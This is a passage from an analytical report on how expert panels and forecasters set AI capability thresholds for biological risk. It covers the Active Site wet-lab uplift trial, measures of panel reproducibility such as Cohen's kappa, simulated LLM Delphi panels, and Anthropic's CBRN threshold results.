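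Few comparable experiments exist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one among staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Hong and colleagues group it with pilot studies that had ten or fewer participants.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table shows the forecast with models divided by the forecast without them.

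| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and models | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

Chance could explain the error in the overall forecast for the internet group, but not for the group with models. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, so the forecast of 12% could have been right. In the group with models, 4 of 77 succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. That range excludes the overall forecast of 27% and even the superforecasters' 16%. Dropouts don't explain the gap either, since 4 successes among the 64 people in that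 group who attended regularly is still only 6%.

The people who ran the trial had been even more optimistic. To calculate how many participants they needed, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science, so this may be a general tendency that has little to do with biology or AI.

The evidence that superforecasters did better than experts is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the superforecasters with all the experts, and the virologists with everyone else, on both forecasts. None of the four comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level. The virologists' forecast for the group with models came closest, with a p-value of 0.065. For the superforecasters, the p-values were 0.24 with models and 0.73 without. The t-tests compared means, but the published forecasts are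 medians, so the tests don't quite match the published ranking.

Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers many times. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems too strong when the order was different in up to a quarter of the samples.

Their scoring of individuals gives a somewhat stronger hint. On 12 questions with known answers, the 15 most accurate people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the top 15 of the 77 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. That figure holds only if the virologists' errors were independent, but they may all have overestimated how quickly beginners learn.

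The virologists also predicted uplift better than success rates. Their medians imply that models would multiply success by about 1.3, and Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gives 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This comparison is only suggestive, because a ratio of two medians may not match any forecaster's view. But the virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating beginners, whom they expected to succeed 30% of the time without AI. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it was at the start.

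Superforecasters may tend to give low numbers, which helps when the result is low. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a machine-written summary to be treated with some caution, reports the opposite ranking for the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters in that tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. A convener can't tell from one trial which group to trust on the next question.

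### Why the models helped so little

Users don't get the full benefit of a model's ability, even on a written test. Hindustan Times reports that in a study by Scale Labs, the research division of an AI company, beginners who took the virology test with help from language models scored 28%. That is better than the average virologist but about half of what the latest models score alone, though the beginners may have used older models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although most questions on the virology test include one. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

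A later analysis complicates the trial's apparent support for the view that hands-on skill is what stops beginners. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, presents work from November 2026 in which researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. Of the 60 participants with model access who requested materials, the original paper counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several options, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones. Another four used the wrong method.

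That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Among all 56 people, the success rate was 21%. The models often gave bad advice about the choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

The 41% success rate is probably too high for the others, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better at practical work. Even if all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, success on this task would only have doubled, from 16% to about 32%. If success on the full set of core tasks had also doubled, it would have reached about 10%, still well below the 27% that forecasters expected. Bad advice therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Newer models might also help more with the other tasks, which this calculation leaves out.

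The trial cast doubt on the practical relevance of SecureBio's written test, so SecureBio has some stake in the question. However, Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often suggested the wrong materials.

### What these errors would do to a threshold

If a panel in 2024 had set its threshold at a model matching the top team on the virology test, and its members had shared the forecasters' views, they would have told developers to expect such a model after 2030. A developer that planned its safeguards around that date would have had none ready when the model arrived in April 2025, more than five years earlier. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

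Overestimating how much models help in the laboratory makes a threshold too strict. In the hypothetical case from the discussion of tolerated risk, the regulator could permit an uplift of up to 1.67. A panel that used the 77 forecasters' medians would estimate the uplift from mid-2025 models at about 2.3, which is over that limit. The trial's pooled estimate of 1.32 is under the limit, but its interval extends to 2.35, so a cautious regulator could still treat the models as over it.

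Overestimating how well beginners do without AI can cause even more trouble, because the permitted uplift shrinks as the attackers' success rate without AI grows. Suppose that the laboratory work is one stage of the attack and that beginners actually complete it 6.6% of the time. A panel that estimates 12% would overestimate the attackers' overall success rate without AI by a factor of 1.8, which would lower the permitted uplift from 1.67 to 0.92. Because this is below 1, the panel would conclude that no capability threshold could keep the risk within the limit. The virologists' estimate of 30% would lower the permitted uplift to 0.37.

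The belief that a written test captures real laboratory skill could have produced both the late forecast for the test and the high forecast for the trial. Experts who believe this would expect AI to need a long time to pass the test, and would expect a model that passes to be very useful in a laboratory. This is speculative, since the two forecasts came from different surveys, but it would explain why the errors don't cancel out. A developer that relied on such experts would be unprepared when a model passed the test, and would then overestimate what the pass meant.

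Something like this may have happened in 2025. Hindustan Times reported that results on the virology test influenced companies' decisions to add safeguards. The trial later suggested that models were less useful to beginners than those scores implied. The safeguards may still have been a sensible precaution, because nobody had the trial results yet.

A convener can reduce both errors by asking the panel separate questions about the test score, how often beginners succeed without AI, and how much more a model with that score would help them. Researchers can then check each answer against a different result, which they couldn't do if a single question about when models will become dangerous combined all three.

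### From a trial to an attack

Some of the same people worked on several of these comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both sets of forecasts, and Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study, the trial and the report on bioterrorism. This overlap makes the results easier to connect, but it also means the field relies on a few people's choice of questions.

The models in the trial are also now more than a year old. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial. It puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, similar to the cost of leading written tests, and suggests repeating such trials about twice a year.

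The institute has already collected forecasts for repeats of the study. After the forecasters learned the 2025 results, their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, which is surprisingly close agreement given that chance alone would typically move the result in a group of 77 by about 3 percentage points. The forecasters may have anchored on the figures they had just seen. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes.

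Even a perfect forecast of a repeat study's results would not predict an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants performed the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. They did not have to avoid detection or release anything. They were also beginners, so the results provide little evidence of how much a model would help a skilled group.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range. After learning the trial's result, the whole group lowered its median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which models raised success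 fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate only about doubled, to 0.7%.

The outcome in 2028 won't do much to test the 2025 study's risk estimates either. The probability of a year without a human-caused epidemic is 99.7% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. One such year therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.01, and it would take roughly 190 in a row to favour it by a factor of ten.

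## Whether a second panel would draw the same line

It could take 190 years to learn whether a risk estimate was right, but a convener can learn much sooner whether the procedure behind it gives the same answer twice. A panel's answer is stable if the same panel gives it again when asked later, and reproducible if a second, comparable panel gives the same answer to the same question. A dozen people with firm but unusual opinions would give stable answers, but another dozen might disagree with them completely. Neither property guarantees accuracy, because two panels that have read the same mistaken report can agree on a wrong answer.

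### Why agreement within one panel shows neither

People who have discussed a question, or read each other's comments on it, no longer give independent answers. If only one of the two groups in SaferAI's cybersecurity pilot had met, Murray and colleagues could have reported close agreement about the hardest exercise, but the answer would have depended on which group met.

Whether a panel agrees also depends on how agreement is defined. RAND's medical panels rate procedures from 1 to 9. A median of 7 to 9 normally means that a procedure is appropriate, and a median of 4 to 6 means that its value is uncertain. Under one definition in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a panel agrees if all its ratings fall within any three-point range. Suppose one panel of nine gives a procedure two 6s, four 7s and three 8s, and another gives it one 5, four 6s and four 7s. Both panels agree by this definition,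 but the first has a median of 7 and finds the procedure appropriate, while the second has a median of 6 and finds its value uncertain.

A divided panel can also be reproducible. If a second group of specialists had split in the same way as the 2015 bioweapons panel, the split would have been a reliable finding. Some panels are designed to bring out the reasons for experts' disagreement rather than settle it. *Continuity and disruption in UK energy system change* describes one such panel, a two-round Policy Delphi held in the winter of 2017/18. A second panel would replicate that kind of study if it raised the same arguments, even if its average ratings were different.

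### How to test each one

To test stability, the convener asks the members the same question again after a gap, without reminding them of their first answers or giving them new evidence. The gap has to be long enough for members to forget their answers but short enough that little has changed. This is difficult for AI, because several new models can come out within a few months. The convener can reduce the problem by specifying the model and date in the question, and by asking members which news, if any, changed their minds.

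A retest should compare each member's two answers as well as the two medians. Suppose five members first estimate 1, 3, 5, 8 and 20 successful attacks per 1,000 groups, and three months later, listed in the same order, they estimate 20, 8, 5, 3 and 1. The median is 5 both times, although four of the five have changed their minds.

Testing reproducibility takes more people because it requires two panels. The convener recruits one pool of experts, divides it at random into two panels with the same mix of professions, and gives both the same question and evidence. The panels should have separate facilitators and no contact with each other. If different people chose each panel's members, the convener couldn't tell whether a difference in the results came from the choice of members or from the discussion.

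Even this test can miss a shared fault. If the briefing pack contains an anchor, such as the 25% baseline in SaferAI's pilot, both panels will see it. A stricter test would have a second convener write a new question and briefing pack from the same general worry. If the two thresholds still matched, that would be much stronger evidence, because many of the decisions that affect a threshold come before anyone gives an estimate.

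Some of the difference between panels comes from chance in who is selected. Suppose experts' estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of ten of the middle estimate. If a convener draws two panels of 12 at random and takes each panel's geometric mean, the two results will typically differ by a factor of about 2.6, and about one time in twenty by a factor of more than six. With 48 people on each panel, the typical difference falls to a factor of 1.6.

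A factor of 2.6 can change a threshold substantially. In the invented case of a regulator who tolerates one attack in a thousand years, halving the estimated number of attempts was enough to raise the threshold from a test score of 75% to 90%. The convener should therefore compare the panels' final thresholds as well as the estimates that produced them.

### Cohen's kappa

When panels sort things into categories, the simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree. But two panels that labelled everything at random would also agree on some of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

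$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each panel used each label as often as it did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two panels sort 20 capabilities. They agree that 8 are hazardous and 6 are not. Of the remaining 6, each panel calls 3 hazardous that the other doesn't.

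| | Panel 2: hazardous | Panel 2: not hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1: hazardous | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Panel 1: not hazardous | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The panels agree on 14 of 20, so $p_o = 0.70$. Each calls 55% of the capabilities hazardous, so by chance they would both say "hazardous" $0.55 \times 0.55 = 0.3025$ of the time and both say "not hazardous" $0.45 \times 0.45 = 0.2025$ of the time. That makes $p_e = 0.505$, and

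$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.39$$

The panels' agreement is therefore about 39% of the way from chance to perfect, which is much less impressive than 70%. *Fallacies and Possible Remedies of the SYNTAX Score*, an article about a score for grading coronary artery disease, gives the customary labels for a version of kappa. Values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", and above 0.8 "almost perfect". These labels are only conventions, and a regulator might reasonably want more than "moderate" agreement before relying on a panel to block a model's release.

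Twenty items are also too few to measure agreement precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about zero to 0.8, so the panels might agree no better than chance or very well. With 200 items and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.27 to 0.52. Medical panels often rate hundreds of patient descriptions, but an AI panel may have only a handful of capabilities to judge. A convener could get more items by writing short descriptions of imaginary models that differ in one respect at a time.

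Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the two panels had agreed that 13 capabilities were hazardous and 1 was not, and had split the other 6 as before, they would still have agreed on 70%. But chance alone would have produced 68% agreement, and kappa would have been only 0.06. This is a reason to publish the full table, which would show where the panels disagreed.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If a panel uses ordered levels such as low, medium, high and critical, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between high and critical as less serious than one between low and critical.

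The cardiology article also gives an example of people learning to agree while remaining wrong. Cardiologists' agreement on the score rose from a kappa of 0.33 after basic training to 0.76 after advanced training, yet they still scored the number of diseased sites too low. Training panel members to use a term in the same way could similarly make their answers more consistent, whether or not the trainer's interpretation is good.

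### The nearest evidence from AI

None of the AI convenings discussed so far had a second panel independently set the same threshold. A replication could exist elsewhere, especially one that a company or government has kept private.

SaferAI's two groups came closest to being parallel panels because they used the same materials and followed the same steps. Across the five exercises, their average final estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, but the gap ranged from about 1 point on the easiest exercise to 34 on the hardest. A convener who compared two such panels only on weak models could conclude that they agree closely, but the threshold is likely to depend on strong models.

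The two groups' estimates began to diverge early. The medians of their private answers were 29% and 25.5% in the first exercise, and 41% and 27% in the second. The first discussion may have pushed the groups apart, or the harder second exercise may have exposed a difference that was already there.

With so few people, the difference could also come from who was in which group. Five experts gave private first answers to the hardest exercise, and the two lowest came from the two members of group B. Random assignment to a group of three and a group of two would put the people with the two lowest answers in the smaller group one time in ten. Murray and colleagues didn't assign people at random, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

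Results from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute seem more consistent. The 2025 study and the later survey connected with the Active Site trial both had a median estimate of 0.3% for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028.

The two surveys asked different questions, however. Only the second counted outbreaks that qualified by economic damage alone, so people with the same beliefs should have given an equal or higher probability the second time. The first 0.3% also came only from experts, while the second came from a group that was about two-fifths superforecasters. Some people may have taken part in both surveys, and others may have seen the first result before they answered.

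The exact match is also partly luck. In the second survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median of the 77 people surveyed could differ from the median of the wider pool of forecasters by a factor of three. The two surveys are weak evidence that groups recruited by the same organisation give answers of similar size.

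### Asking the same people again

The later survey also comes closest to testing whether estimates are stable, because 65 of its 77 forecasters answered again after three months. Parry and colleagues report that 26 of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median for these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so dropouts don't explain the fall.

Before answering again, though, the forecasters had learned the trial's results and seen one another's predictions. The change in their answers therefore combines ordinary wavering with learning from evidence and moving towards the group. Three months of AI news could also have affected the answers. When people have good reason to change their minds, a changed answer doesn't show that their judgment is unstable, and some may keep the same answer out of stubbornness.

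Some of the movement was probably a response to the evidence. If each of the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to 9 would have occurred less than 1% of the time. But people who have seen the same summary of forecasts don't move independently, so the 1% figure overstates how clear the result is. The forecasters also cut their estimates of what novices could achieve in a laboratory by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk, which makes sense because the trial tested laboratory work, not attacks.

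The narrower spread is harder to interpret. The range of estimates shrank considerably in the second survey, and Parry and colleagues suggest that both the trial's results and the other forecasts created greater consensus. Their design can't separate the two effects, so the forecasters may have learned from the results, or some may simply have moved towards the middle after seeing the other forecasts.

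A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is also small compared with the uncertainty in the median. A footnote in the post seems to give the first median for all 77 people as 0.2%, while the main text gives it as 0.3%. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changed the median as much as the trial's results did.

The organisers could have run a cleaner test just by asking for three new estimates in the same session, one before revealing anything, one after showing the trial's results, and one after showing the other forecasts. The change from the original estimate to the first new one would measure stability, although three months of news would still affect it. The later changes would show how much the forecasters responded to the trial's results and to each other's forecasts.

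### Parallel panels in medicine

Medicine has a much more direct test of reproducibility. *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* (Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues, 1998) examines RAND's method for deciding when a medical procedure is appropriate. The researchers set up three panels of nine experts for each of two procedures, coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy (removing the womb). They chose the members by stratified random sampling from specialist societies' lists of nominees. The panels for each procedure independently rated the same patient descriptions.

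| Judgment | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularization inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularization necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The panels agreed slightly more often about whether revascularization was inappropriate than about whether it was necessary, but the kappa for inappropriateness was much lower, presumably because they rarely called it inappropriate and so would often have agreed by chance. If the panels used the label about equally often, 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.52 imply that each called about 55 of every 1,000 descriptions inappropriate. Any other panel would then call only about 30 of those 55 inappropriate.

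AI panels could easily have the same problem. Most things a model can do are harmless, and any two panels would agree about them. Two panels could therefore agree on 95% of a long list of capabilities even if they disagreed about nearly half of the ones that either panel considered dangerous.

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100%, which presumably means that it was about twice as high under the strictest panel's criteria as under the most lenient panel's. The proportion classified as necessary varied by 20%. The researchers concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but shouldn't, by themselves, direct an individual's care.

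This conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone who sets capability thresholds, because a developer uses a threshold to make a decision about one model. But conveners can repeat the test on real cases. If one panel sets its threshold at a score of 75% and another at 84%, the convener can count the existing models that score between the two. If there are none, the disagreement has no immediate effect, but a model that scores 80% would need safeguards under the 75% threshold and not under the 84% one.

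Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) conjecture in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* that the results differed between procedures because panels are most reliable when they can extrapolate from solid scientific evidence and the outcomes are relatively objective. There is little such evidence about AI-assisted biological attacks, so a threshold panel's judgments would probably be less reproducible than those of the heart panels. Panels that judged a single harmless laboratory task might do better, because researchers can run trials of it.

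A panel's mix of professions also affects its ratings. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, doctors in related specialties rate it lower, and primary care doctors rate it lowest. Forecasts of the Active Site trial also differed by profession. If one threshold panel has six virologists and the next has two, their thresholds may differ more because of who was recruited than because the method is unstable.

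Medical panels have sometimes done well with little evidence. In 1984, a panel rated reasons for carotid endarterectomy, an operation on an artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial existed. Over the next 14 years, researchers completed six more. The trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of case, which made up about 30% of the operations performed, and refuted none, but they left most of the operations untested. The doctors on the panel also worked in a field where people regularly saw the results of surgery, whereas nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted attacks.

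Planning a replication from the beginning need not cost much more. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care for Youth*, a protocol for an online Delphi study in medicine, includes two panels and a check on whether their final results replicate. A convener with 24 experts could likewise run two panels of 12 and publish both thresholds before bringing everyone together to discuss the difference. Each panel's answer would be noisier than a single panel of 24's, but readers would see how much the threshold depends on who is on the panel.

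### What one panel's answers can show

If an organizer can convene only one panel, statistical methods can partly show whether a second would draw the same line. In a bootstrap, a computer repeatedly takes a random sample of the panel's answers, putting each answer back before drawing the next, and recalculates the result from each sample. This shows how much the result depends on particular members.

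In the earlier comparison of pooling rules, the median of the five invented estimates was below the regulator's tolerance of 1% and the mean was above it. But under either rule, about one bootstrap sample in three would reverse the verdict. The median is 1% or higher in about 32% of samples. In about 33%, the highest estimate, 10%, doesn't appear and the mean is no higher than 1%.

Murray and colleagues defend their small panel partly by citing a 2005 paper in which Akins and colleagues applied the bootstrap to a Delphi panel. Akins and colleagues wrote that Delphi studies with fewer than ten participants are rare, but that researchers may use a small sample with confidence when a field has few experts. But in SaferAI's pilot, both members of group B gave 38% as their final answer to the hardest exercise, so bootstrapping their answers would give 38% every time and could not reveal that another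 group would say 70% or more. Bootstrapping relies on the panel being a fair sample of all the relevant experts, which is part of what a second panel would test.

Fitch and colleagues describe a Dutch computer program with a similar limit. It used the pattern of one panel's ratings across many types of patient to predict whether a repeat of the panel process would again find a treatment appropriate. For one type of patient with an enlarged prostate, it gave a 96% chance that a repeat would again favour surgery. But the program was based only on the original panel's ratings, so it could smooth out odd individual ratings but could not measure how differently another set of doctors might judge the same patients.

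Cross-validation of Cooke's classical model tests the experts' weights on seed questions that were held back when the weights were calculated. Good results show that the same experts' performance carries over from one set of questions with known answers to another. They don't show that a second set of experts would give the same answer to the target question, or that performance on questions about food prices or test scores carries over to questions about attacks.

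A convener can also check whether a panel's answers contradict each other. In 1996, a Spanish heart panel met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among its ratings of about 2,000 types of case. Most involved borderline cases, where a small change in one or two members' ratings would have altered the classification. An AI panel would be clearly inconsistent if it called one hypothetical model hazardous but called another safe, even though the second could do everything the first could and more. A second panel is most likely to classify borderline cases differently, so they deserve the most discussion.

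### Simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz propose a method, Scalable Delphi, for repeating a panel in minutes instead of months. They instruct a language model to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, and to act as the mediator. The simulated experts go through the usual Delphi rounds, and the mean of their final estimates is the panel's answer.

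Lorenz and Fritz ran SaferAI's five exercises with two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters to see how much the roles mattered.

| Comparison | Average difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human group A and human group B | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.1 panel and human group A | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.1 panel and human group A | 12.8 |
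| GPT-5.1 panel with specialists and with superforecasters | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.1 panel with specialists and with superforecasters | 1.9 |

The GPT-5.1 panel was closer to group A than group B was, but group A had only three members on the harder exercises, and nobody knows whether it was right. Since the two human groups were 16.6 points apart, the GPT-5.1 panel must also have differed from group B by at least 11.6 points on average. It would be equally fair to say that the simulated panel was closer to one side of an unresolved disagreement between the human groups.

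On the exercise called "Unbreakable", the simulated panels estimated 51% to 61%, while no human's final answer was above 45%. This contradicts Lorenz and Fritz's statement that the simulated estimates fall within the range of human judgments. The fastest human team had taken two hours on this exercise, but two experts in the pilot doubted that it was as hard as the time suggested. Both models may have treated the time as a reliable measure of difficulty. If so, they shared an error, and running either model again would probably have repeated it.

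The test with superforecasters suggests the same conclusion. Lorenz and Fritz attribute the good results mainly to the Delphi structure rather than the specialists' knowledge. But they kept that structure in both versions, so the comparison can't show what it contributes. A simpler explanation is that the answers came from the same model whatever role it played. The choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of roles, because the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels must have differed by at least 7.8 points on average.

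Under the formula for the effective number of experts, five simulated experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent experts, and a thousand would be worth hardly any more. The 0.9 is invented, but a high correlation is plausible when every member has the same training. The panel's mean could stay nearly the same from run to run and still be far from the truth. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, although companies train their models on much of the same text.

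The method did better where Lorenz and Fritz could check the answers. When the simulated panels estimated AI agents' hidden success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.87 to 0.95. But correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the true rates, so adding 10 points to every estimate would not change it. The task was also closer to filling in a missing test score than to judging how a score translates into harm.

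One of the benchmarks, Cybench, came out before the models' training cutoff, so the models may have memorized some results. Lorenz and Fritz argue against this because the estimates were poor when they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. But hiding the names would also have prevented a model from using a memorized result. The other two benchmarks are better evidence because they came out later and the simulated panels still did well on them.

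Results from other simulated panels are less favourable. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 comparison by Mueller and colleagues in which AI and human panels' ratings of scenarios correlated at only 0.64. The AI ratings tended to be more extreme and too positive, and attempts to imitate particular experts failed.

Simulated panels are probably more useful for finding faults in an elicitation than for replacing the second panel. A convener can't make people forget a number they have seen, but can repeatedly restart a language model with no memory of it. The convener could test two versions of the briefing pack, one mentioning an outside estimate of 10% and the other an estimate of 40%. If the simulated answers are higher with the higher number, the convener has a reason to remove the outside estimate before any expert reads the pack. Lorenz and Fritz present the method as a complement to human judgment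 on high-stakes questions. They have tested it only in cybersecurity, and they list biosecurity among the fields where it still needs validation.

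## Recording a threshold and deciding when to change it

A second panel can repeat the first panel's work only if the first left a full record. That record also helps outsiders judge whether a developer that wants to change a threshold has a good reason or is trying to keep its next model from crossing it.

### What a panel should leave behind

The record should start with the exact question, every definition and the briefing pack, because members answered that wording, not the final report's summary of it. If the convener reworded the question between rounds, the record should include both versions and the answers to each. It should also state the rule for choosing members, how many people declined, who funded the panel and what interests the members had.

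The record should also contain the anonymous individual answers from every round, so that readers can try a different pooling rule. It should give the date the convener chose the pooling rule, so that readers can tell whether the convener had already seen the answers.

A note that "some members disagreed" is nearly useless. Readers need to know how many disagreed, which line they preferred and why. An entry for an invented panel might read:

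> Of 31 people invited, 12 answered question 4 (attached) on 3 March 2027. Nine accepted a line at 75% on test T. Two preferred 60%, because they expect users to get more out of a model than testers do. One wanted no line, because the panel had no evidence on delivery. The convener chose the geometric mean for combining estimates on 10 January, before seeing any of them. The line lapses on 3 March 2028. The convener will reopen it sooner if three models score above 90%, or if a trial with at least 100 people per group finds uplift outside the panel's range of 1.2 to 4.

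The panel writes the conditions for changing a threshold before anyone knows which developer they will help. It should also state which part of the decision each condition reopens. For example, a new trial might change the estimate of uplift, but it gives a developer no reason to renegotiate the tolerated risk.

### A reporting standard and its invented panel

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 outside experts and arrived at 28 criteria. A report earns a point, half a point or nothing on each. The score covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it completely.

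Several of the criteria would suit a threshold panel. Developers must state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they fixed those scores before the test. They must also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and describe any notable disagreement about the results.

A developer with no human score to compare with the model's has to explain the model's score in another way. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using expert opinion, ideally from a Delphi process. Their sample passage of good reporting describes eight independent biosecurity experts: four senior academics, two people with biodefence experience and two specialists in evaluating biological capabilities. In it, the experts agree after three Delphi rounds that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and that anything higher is highly concerning.

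This panel never existed. McCaslin and colleagues label the passage "Example Text", and nobody should cite the 45–65% band as an expert finding.

A real report could look just like this passage, which omits the question the experts answered and the definition of consensus. It gives no individual answers, so the 45% could be a figure that all eight experts proposed or the average of guesses from 20% to 70%. The word "concerning" mixes an estimate of danger with a view about how much danger to accept. A score in the band "possibly" requires more monitoring and a higher one "could" warrant stronger safeguards, so a developer could do nothing at 70% and still claim to have followed the panel.

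The panel would also have had to choose in advance which figure to compare with its band. Another of the sample passages describes an imaginary model that averages 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and scores 68.8% in its best run. If the band applied to the same test, the average would be moderately concerning, the lower end of the interval would fall below the band, and the best run would be highly concerning. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if developers also describe the main uncertainties of such a comparison, which their own sample doesn't do.

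Their sample passage on dissent is better because it shows who disagreed about what and how the company responded. In it, three of the eight members of an imaginary safety team object to a risk rating, each for a different reason. Three outside experts then vote two to one in favor of the majority's position, and the company keeps the rating but agrees to re-evaluate the model sooner.

### Withholding details without losing trust

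Some of this record could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit sensitive details from a public report if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party. They also provide a sample redacted test question, which blacks out the pathogen and the method but still states that the question is of about average difficulty.

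If a threshold panel withholds its estimates for each stage of an attack, the outside body could recalculate the published threshold from them and check that the public summary of the dissent is fair. The body's statement should list what it saw and what it checked, because "we reviewed the process" could mean only that it spent an hour talking to the panel. The convener can also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the file.

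A reviewer's independence depends partly on who picks them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports and to request reviews. This is better than letting management choose alone, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

### Anthropic's biological thresholds, 2023 to 2026

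Anthropic has changed its thresholds over time. It began with fixed comparisons, such as a 25% gain in accuracy over using Google alone. In March 2025 it added CBRN-4, an upper threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, which covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

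That May, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, and it released the model with stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Attention then moved to the upper threshold, and one of the main tests was the trial mentioned earlier, in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for a demanding virology task. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring. Anthropic registered two warning signals in advance: a mean score more than twice that of an internet-only group, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

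| | Mean score with the model | Uplift over the internet-only group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Warning signal | | Above 2 | Below 4.5 |

An uplift of 1.97 implies that the internet-only group scored about 0.339, so the group with Opus 4.5 would have reached the threshold by scoring 0.678 instead of 0.668.

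Anthropic compared each group with its own control group because the Opus 4.5 participants had four days and the Opus 4 participants had two. That was the right choice, but the ratio depends heavily on which control group is used. Against the weaker control group from the Opus 4 trial, the Opus 4.5 ratio would have been about 2.4. A threshold set as a ratio can also become impossible to cross. If an internet-only group scored above 0.5, even perfect protocols from the other group would score less than twice as high.

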